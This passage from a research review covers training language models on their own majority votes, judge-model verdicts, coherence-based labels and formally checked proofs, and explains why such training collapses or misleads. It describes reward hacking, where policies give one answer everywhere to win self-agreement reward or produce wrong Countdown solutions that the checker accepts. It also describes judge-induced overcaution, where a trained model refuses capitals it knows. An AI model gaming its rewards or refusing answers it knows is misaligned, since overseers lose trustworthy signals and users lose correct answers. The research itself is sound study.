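In these comparisons, Wilson and colleagues excluded questions on which a model's 16 answers were all wrong or all right, which removed 92 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. When every answer is wrong, correct labels produce no update, but the vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. Putting the excluded questions back raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, although the corrected cosine was still 0.985. Votes may therefore add far more noise on a very hard set of questions than these results suggest.

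### From single updates to long runs

The formula from He and colleagues describes where training ends if learning on one question doesn't affect the others, while the result from Wilson and colleagues describes the direction of a single update shared by many questions. The two are compatible, and explaining a real training run seems to require both.

The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were right on 66.4% of MATH-500. After training with TTRL, 83.4% of its single answers were right. If the model had only grown more confident in its original majority answers, its accuracy would not have risen above 66.4%, so something it learnt from some questions must have corrected its majority answers on others. Wilson and colleagues saw this directly on 134 hard problems that they had not used for training. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these, and 13 of them became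 right within 20 steps. Of the 68 that had been right, only 3 became wrong.

The collapse also requires questions to affect one another, though He and colleagues assume in their proof that questions don't. If every majority answer stayed the same, accuracy on the training questions would settle at that of the first vote, which is usually more accurate than a single answer. Accuracy can fall close to zero only if majority answers that were right at first become wrong.

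Ye and colleagues' results suggest how this happens. As accuracy collapsed, the number of different final answers in each batch fell quickly, until the model was giving the same answer across whole batches. A policy that answers 7 to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the full reward. Because it applies the same rule to every question, its errors share a direction and don't cancel. Under Wilson and colleagues' account, errors of this kind would do damage, though they didn't observe them in the updates they measured.

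Ye and colleagues tried to block this shortcut by leaving the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so that training could change only the reasoning before it. Their models didn't collapse, and the average scores were within 0.7 points of those from training on correct labels. They also changed the reward from all-or-nothing to the share of samples that gave the same answer, so the masking may not fully explain these results.

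Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only 26 steps, too short to show a collapse like the one He and colleagues saw after about 1,000. Over nine of the 26 steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03. Even that small correlation would add up. If it held for 1,000 steps of equal size, the accumulated error would be more than five times as large as with unrelated errors. The updates from correct labels had a cosine of 0.40 between steps and would accumulate faster still, so the correlation between errors probably wouldn't ruin a model by itself. To do that, the errors would have to become more alike during training, as they do when the model starts to favour one answer everywhere.

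Even in those short runs, training on labels improved accuracy more than training on votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with labels. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers had risen by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with labels. Training on votes therefore mostly made the model more likely to give, on the first try, an answer that it could already reach by voting. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap between votes and labels, so errors that a larger batch would cancel can't be the main cause.

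The votes also have to come from the current model. When Wilson and colleagues used the untrained model's votes to grade the answers of the model after 20 steps, the pseudo-labels were almost as accurate as those from the current model's votes (33% right versus 35%), but they produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98%. A developer therefore can't save money by collecting votes once at the start and reusing them.

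### Differences between models and subjects

The same reward can improve one model and cause another to collapse. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With majority voting as the reward, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving, on mathematics and science. It had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. The more general Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. With self-certainty as the reward, training collapsed in every setting.

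Ye and colleagues' results look better than these, with their Llama model gaining almost as much from votes as from labels, but they picked the best checkpoint from each collapsing run, whereas Rahman and colleagues examined the effects of prolonged training. A good first update also doesn't guarantee a good run, since Wilson and colleagues had found that votes and labels pushed the untrained Llama 3.2 3B in the same direction.

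Rahman and colleagues also tested how many wrong labels a model can train on and still improve. They replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the label a mistaken vote would produce. The Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama's results got worse once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen's on the graph puzzles, which are rare in the text that models learn from.

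They think the difference lies in whether a model learns to reason, which carries over to new questions, or memorises answers. When they trained on just eight maths problems with correct labels, Llama 3.2 3B came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But Llama's score on MATH-500 had risen by only 10.8 points, compared with 29.7 for Qwen. Another language model compared Llama's reasoning with its answers and judged that the reasoning often didn't support the correct ones.

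He and colleagues found similar differences in how long models train before collapsing. In settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training on labels. They suggest using the collapse to choose which model to train, and say that this test takes little compute and requires no labels. But they define collapse as the point when less than 1% of a model's rewards match the correct ones, and checking that requires labels.

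A developer can prepare a weak model for this kind of training. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 maths problems with their reasoning written out. After that, majority voting clearly improved its results. Giving the model only the final solutions to the same problems didn't work. The mathematical text made the gains larger.

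This preparation relied on correct answers. Rahman and colleagues kept only examples of reasoning that reached the right answer. They also used labels to choose the problems for reinforcement learning, discarding those that a model solved in all 16 attempts or in none. Discarding the unsolved problems removed the questions on which a vote can only do harm, because every answer the model gave was wrong. A developer without labels would have to leave those questions in. Checking answers instead of counting them may avoid some of these difficulties, and models in a study by He and colleagues improved steadily at an arithmetic game when they graded their own answers.

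## Training on another model's verdicts

A policy trained on its own votes gets no information from other models. A separate judge might supply some, but the policy could also learn the judge's errors.

Training on AI feedback began as a way to use fewer human labels. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a model to decide which of two answers better followed a list of written principles, and the model's verdicts replaced human labels about harmfulness. People still wrote the principles and supplied the labels about helpfulness. In 2024, researchers at Meta introduced self-rewarding models, in which one model wrote answers, graded them and trained on the grades. It had first learnt to write and grade from answers that people had written and ranked.

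Laboratories now also train judges for tasks where comparing final answers isn't enough. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek alternated between improving a verifier of mathematical proofs and using it to improve the model that writes them. A second check, called meta-verification, caught many cases where the verifier reported faults that didn't exist. When new proofs became hard to verify, DeepSeek used more computation to check them and trained the verifier on the resulting verdicts, so this step needed no human labels. DeepSeek also rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own reasoning before it finished.

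### What a policy learns from its judge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined how much of a grader's knowledge carries over to questions that the model it grades never trained on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each run used 750 questions from one of three datasets (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) for training and about 750 others for testing. Across 814 runs, the graders included an answer key, five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers chose.

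An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. The open judges gave each answer a probability of being correct. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learnt to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore also raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained models' answers.

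Training on verdicts on single answers hardly affected the policy's answers to new questions. One artificial grader accepted wrong answers without any pattern. It computed a number from the text of the question and answer, and accepted a wrong answer if the number fell in a fixed 35% of the range. The policy memorised which wrong answers this grader accepted. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

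Correct knowledge transferred almost as poorly. As a baseline, Yue and Vance had the untrained model answer each question 32 times and abstain where its answers agreed least, at the same rate as the trained model. On a scale that gives 100 points for a right answer and 50 for "I don't know", policies trained with the answer key averaged 0.8 points below this baseline. Policies trained with Sonnet averaged 0.3 points above it, and those trained with a judge that saw reference answers averaged 1.0 above it, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

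Training does avoid the need to sample 32 answers. But training with graders that knew the answers produced only about one more correct answer per hundred new questions than training on the model's own votes. The reward can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives, and the grader isn't available when the model answers new questions.

The style of answers learned in training carries over to new questions. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. A grader's doubts about a whole category of question can carry over too.

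### Twelve rejected answers

Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of 270 former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. None of the questions about these capitals appeared in training. After training on PopQA with a strict judge, it refused to name nearly all of those capitals.

| Grader for Llama on PopQA | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
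|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reference answers | 85.9 | 0% |
| Llama's own vote | 82.9 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, usual threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% | 69.0 | 98% |

The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital of the Roman Republic, but at its strictest setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. Suppose the policy answers "Rome" six times in a group of eight and "I don't know" twice. If the judge rejects "Rome", each "Rome" gets an advantage of −0.58 and each "I don't know" gets +1.73. The penalty discourages only the answer "Rome", but the policy can also learn to answer "I don't know" to any question that looks similar.

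The 750 training questions included twelve about former states that Llama answered correctly, and the strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. To test whether these verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of unseen questions about former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. With a stricter grader, the refusal rate rose from 31% to 97%, and it reached 85% with only four of the twelve rejected.

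Llama could still produce most of the capitals it refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of those questions correctly. The judge, OLMo, had rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. Training on these verdicts made the difference almost categorical, as Llama then refused 89% of the first group but only 5% of the second.

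Using a jury of five judges didn't help. Their majority vote, adjusted to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies then refused 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals. The judges often made the same mistakes, much as the panel members did in Kohli's study. When one judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three in the comparison usually rejected it too.

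The usual measures would not reveal the loss, because policies trained with strict judges withheld about as many known answers overall as policies trained with equally strict random rejections (25.5 versus 26.6 per hundred new questions). The judges only changed which answers were withheld. Yue and Vance therefore recommend grading a sample of answers before training and counting the judge's rejections separately for each kind of question. Someone has to identify the right kinds, which is easier for questions about capitals than for medical advice, for example.

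### The model's own vote as the grader

If training on a judge model's verdicts passes on little of its knowledge but does pass on its uncertainty, it might be safer to grade answers without a judge model. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the model before training it. If at least 20 agreed, they treated the most common answer as correct during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

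Policies trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above), averaged over two models and three datasets. After training, they could still name about nine in ten of the former-state capitals they could name before.

This near-tie is partly due to a poor answer key. The vote beat the key only on NQ-open, where the key matches text against short reference answers and rejects 37% to 39% of correct answers. On the other two datasets, the vote averaged about 1.2 points below the key. Training on Sonnet's verdicts gave scores that averaged 2.0 points higher than training on the vote's, so a better grader can still be worth paying for.

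The vote also needs a labelled sample to find how many matching answers to require. On TriviaQA, answers that Qwen gave in 20 of 32 samples were wrong more often than right, and the vote scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this.

Yue and Vance needed to collect the votes only once, whereas Wilson and colleagues found that old votes lost much of their value within 20 steps of training on mathematics. The difference may be due to Yue and Vance's strong KL penalty, which kept the policy's answers close to the original ones. Without the penalty, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed.

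The experiment covered short facts and small models, and the researchers trained only a limited set of weights added to each model. Verdicts on mathematics might pass on more knowledge, because a method that solves one problem often helps with the next, while learning one country's capital doesn't help a model name another's. The researchers repeated the main measurements with three smaller models, but didn't test larger ones or open-ended writing. An experiment with a task about refusing requests was inconclusive because the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories. Both categories that the policies lost came from PopQA, so it is unclear how common such losses are.

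### Internal Coherence Maximization

Another way to train without new labels is to look for a set of verdicts that fit together. Wen and colleagues call their method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It uses a model that has only learnt to predict text, and starts from unlabelled claims such as "this solution is correct" or "answer A is more helpful than answer B". A set of true-or-false labels $D$ gets the score

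$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D),$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label and $I(D)$ counts contradictions. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

For example, the claims to be labelled might be "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true, so the four can't all be labelled true. Labelling both original claims true fits the model's idea of harmlessness. Labelling both false would also follow a single rule, but that rule doesn't fit the model's idea of harmlessness, so it gets a lower score.

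There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to about eight claims and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it compares the permitted combinations of labels and keeps the one with the highest score.
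4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

The number $T$ shrinks as the search goes on, so the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 1 about 90% of the time at the start, but only about 46% after 1,000 steps. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape from a bad start, and ICM can also return to a claim and correct its label.

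Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels and tested them on new claims. In their version of GSM8K, the task is to decide whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct.

| Task | Before training | Human or reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 48% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
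| Alpaca (helpful and harmless replies) | about 50% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On Alpaca, one person labeled each training comparison, while the test used the majority vote of four people, so ICM beat noisy human labels rather than perfect ones.

### From coherent labels to an assistant

The first version of the paper also used ICM to train a chatbot. Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 pairs of replies from the data used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. They labelled 6,000 pairs with ICM, trained a first reward model on those labels, and used it to label the rest. They then trained a final reward model on the full set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

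The researchers then trained the text-predicting version of Claude 3.5 Haiku against each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the one trained on human labels, as scored by the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much longer training, won 92% of comparisons with the assistant trained on human labels, so both assistants in the experiment were fairly weak.

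In the revised paper, Wen and colleagues replaced this experiment with one on Claude 4 Sonnet and got a less favourable result. On average, the assistant trained on ICM labels only matched the one trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The reward model trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs was more accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM. The stronger model seems to have learned distinctions from the human labels that it didn't make by itself.

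ICM can only find a concept that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, where the correct choice was always the poem that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than guessing when it was told only to pick the better poem. Wen and colleagues also say that people would still have to write the principles for an assistant and check that the model interprets them as intended.

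### Attempts to reproduce ICM

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code with settings that the original researchers had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples. On the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. A user without correct labels to check against wouldn't know when to stop. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a Hugging Face community article about a separate reimplementation, reported better results than human-supervised methods, so the failures may depend on the implementation.

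Much simpler methods came close to ICM's published results. Shrivastava and colleagues asked a model for its verdicts, removed contradictions, and put the verdicts into the next prompt as examples. After two rounds, training on the resulting labels achieved 91% to 99% of the gain from training on correct ones. Even examples with random labels gave much of the gain, apparently because they showed the model what the task was. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which made the untrained models look worse than they were.

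The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule against contradictions there used the true labels, because it required answers to the same question to get the same label whenever they were all true or all false. For example, one question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. If the model labels London false, the rule requires it to label Saint Petersburg false too, because the dataset marks both answers as wrong. So the 90.9% in the table is not evidence of what ICM can do without labels.

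When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed. The researchers didn't test ICM at that size, partly because it is slow, since each new label has to be checked against all the earlier ones.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the simple methods and ICM behave alike because they all search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers to which the model assigns the highest joint probability. This works when what the model learnt from text approximates the truth well. Otherwise, the most coherent set of answers may reflect something other than the truth.

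In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that case with the simpler methods. For example, they asked models whether political statements were factually correct. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead, because it was more prominent. The researchers also tried training sets in which nearly every example had the same label, and questions of political opinion with no correct answer. No method was reliable on all of these problems, and adding labels from an easier task helped only partly.

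### Votes that need a proof

Training without new human labels can still include an external check. For example, running a program or checking a formal proof can do without new labels, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. ICM and training on peer-prediction scores can also do without new labels, but their rewards depend entirely on models' judgments. Human labels don't guarantee a good check, as the faulty answer key for NQ-open shows.

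*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to majority voting. The policy answers each mathematics problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. One language model translates the problem and this answer into a statement in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A second model checks whether the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to write a proof, which Lean checks. If Lean accepts a proof, every response with that answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

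When no proof succeeds, the answer may be wrong, or the models may have failed to translate or prove it. Giving every sample 0 would teach the policy nothing, so Chen and colleagues reward the less common answers according to how often they appear. If $\alpha$ is the share of samples with the most common answer, the rewards are

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the most common answer,}\\ \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer.}\end{cases}$$

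Here $z_i$ is the share of the other minority samples that give the same answer as sample $i$, $\bar z$ is the average of these shares, and $c$ is a penalty set at 0.01.

Suppose four of the eight samples give the unproved answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third. After GRPO rescales the rewards, the four get an advantage of about −0.02, the three get +0.84 and the last gets −2.42. The policy therefore learns mainly to prefer the second most common answer to the rarest one. This again amounts to voting without checking which answer is correct, and if the rarest answer is right, training strongly discourages it.

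On average, the method still worked well. The table shows mean scores over nine tests of mathematics, coding and general ability.

| Reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise 0 for all | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
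| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

If the most common answer earns the reward in the last row whether or not a proof succeeds, that reward is identical to a plain majority vote. Yet the scores for the two differ by 4 points on one model and 7 on another. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to rewarding unproved answers, but plain voting rewards them too. The runs may have collapsed at different times, or the scores may come from different stages of training. Either way, the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

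The proofs also don't guarantee that an answer is right. Lean rejects invalid proofs, but it can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. If the translator turns the 14 in $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ into a 10, Lean will correctly confirm that $f(2) = 4$, although the original function gives 0. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed the whole procedure were right, compared with 75.9% of those that Qwen2.5-72B accepted as a judge.

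Translation fails more often on harder problems, where new labels would be most useful. The translator produced a usable Lean statement for 95.4% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 66.7% of those in the 2025 AIME. A failed translation leaves the problem to the unchecked vote, though it doesn't directly reward a wrong candidate. Checking also raised the time per training step from about 100 to 300 seconds at first, although saved results made later steps faster.

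### A policy that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues tested whether a model can usefully check its own answers when checking is much easier than answering. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 19, one solution is $8 \times 3 - 5$.

They trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 of these puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and was then asked, in a separate prompt, whether the solution used each number once and reached the target. Its verdict was the reward. An exact program measured how often the solutions were correct.

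Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy found wrong solutions that the checker accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. Both models did much better when rewarded for the checker's verdicts than when rewarded for confidence. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, and it worked with either of two checking prompts, while the version without that tuning worked with only one.

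He et al. call this an external reward and argue that such checks stay reliable as the policy improves. A program that evaluates the expression does stay reliable, but here the verdicts came from the model in training, and their accuracy fell for a while. In Wang's experiments on school mathematics, training on the verdicts of a separate, larger judge still didn't improve the policies. One likely reason is that a Countdown solution is a single line of arithmetic, while in a written solution mistakes can go undetected in many more ways. For Countdown, a developer could use the program instead of a model's verdicts.
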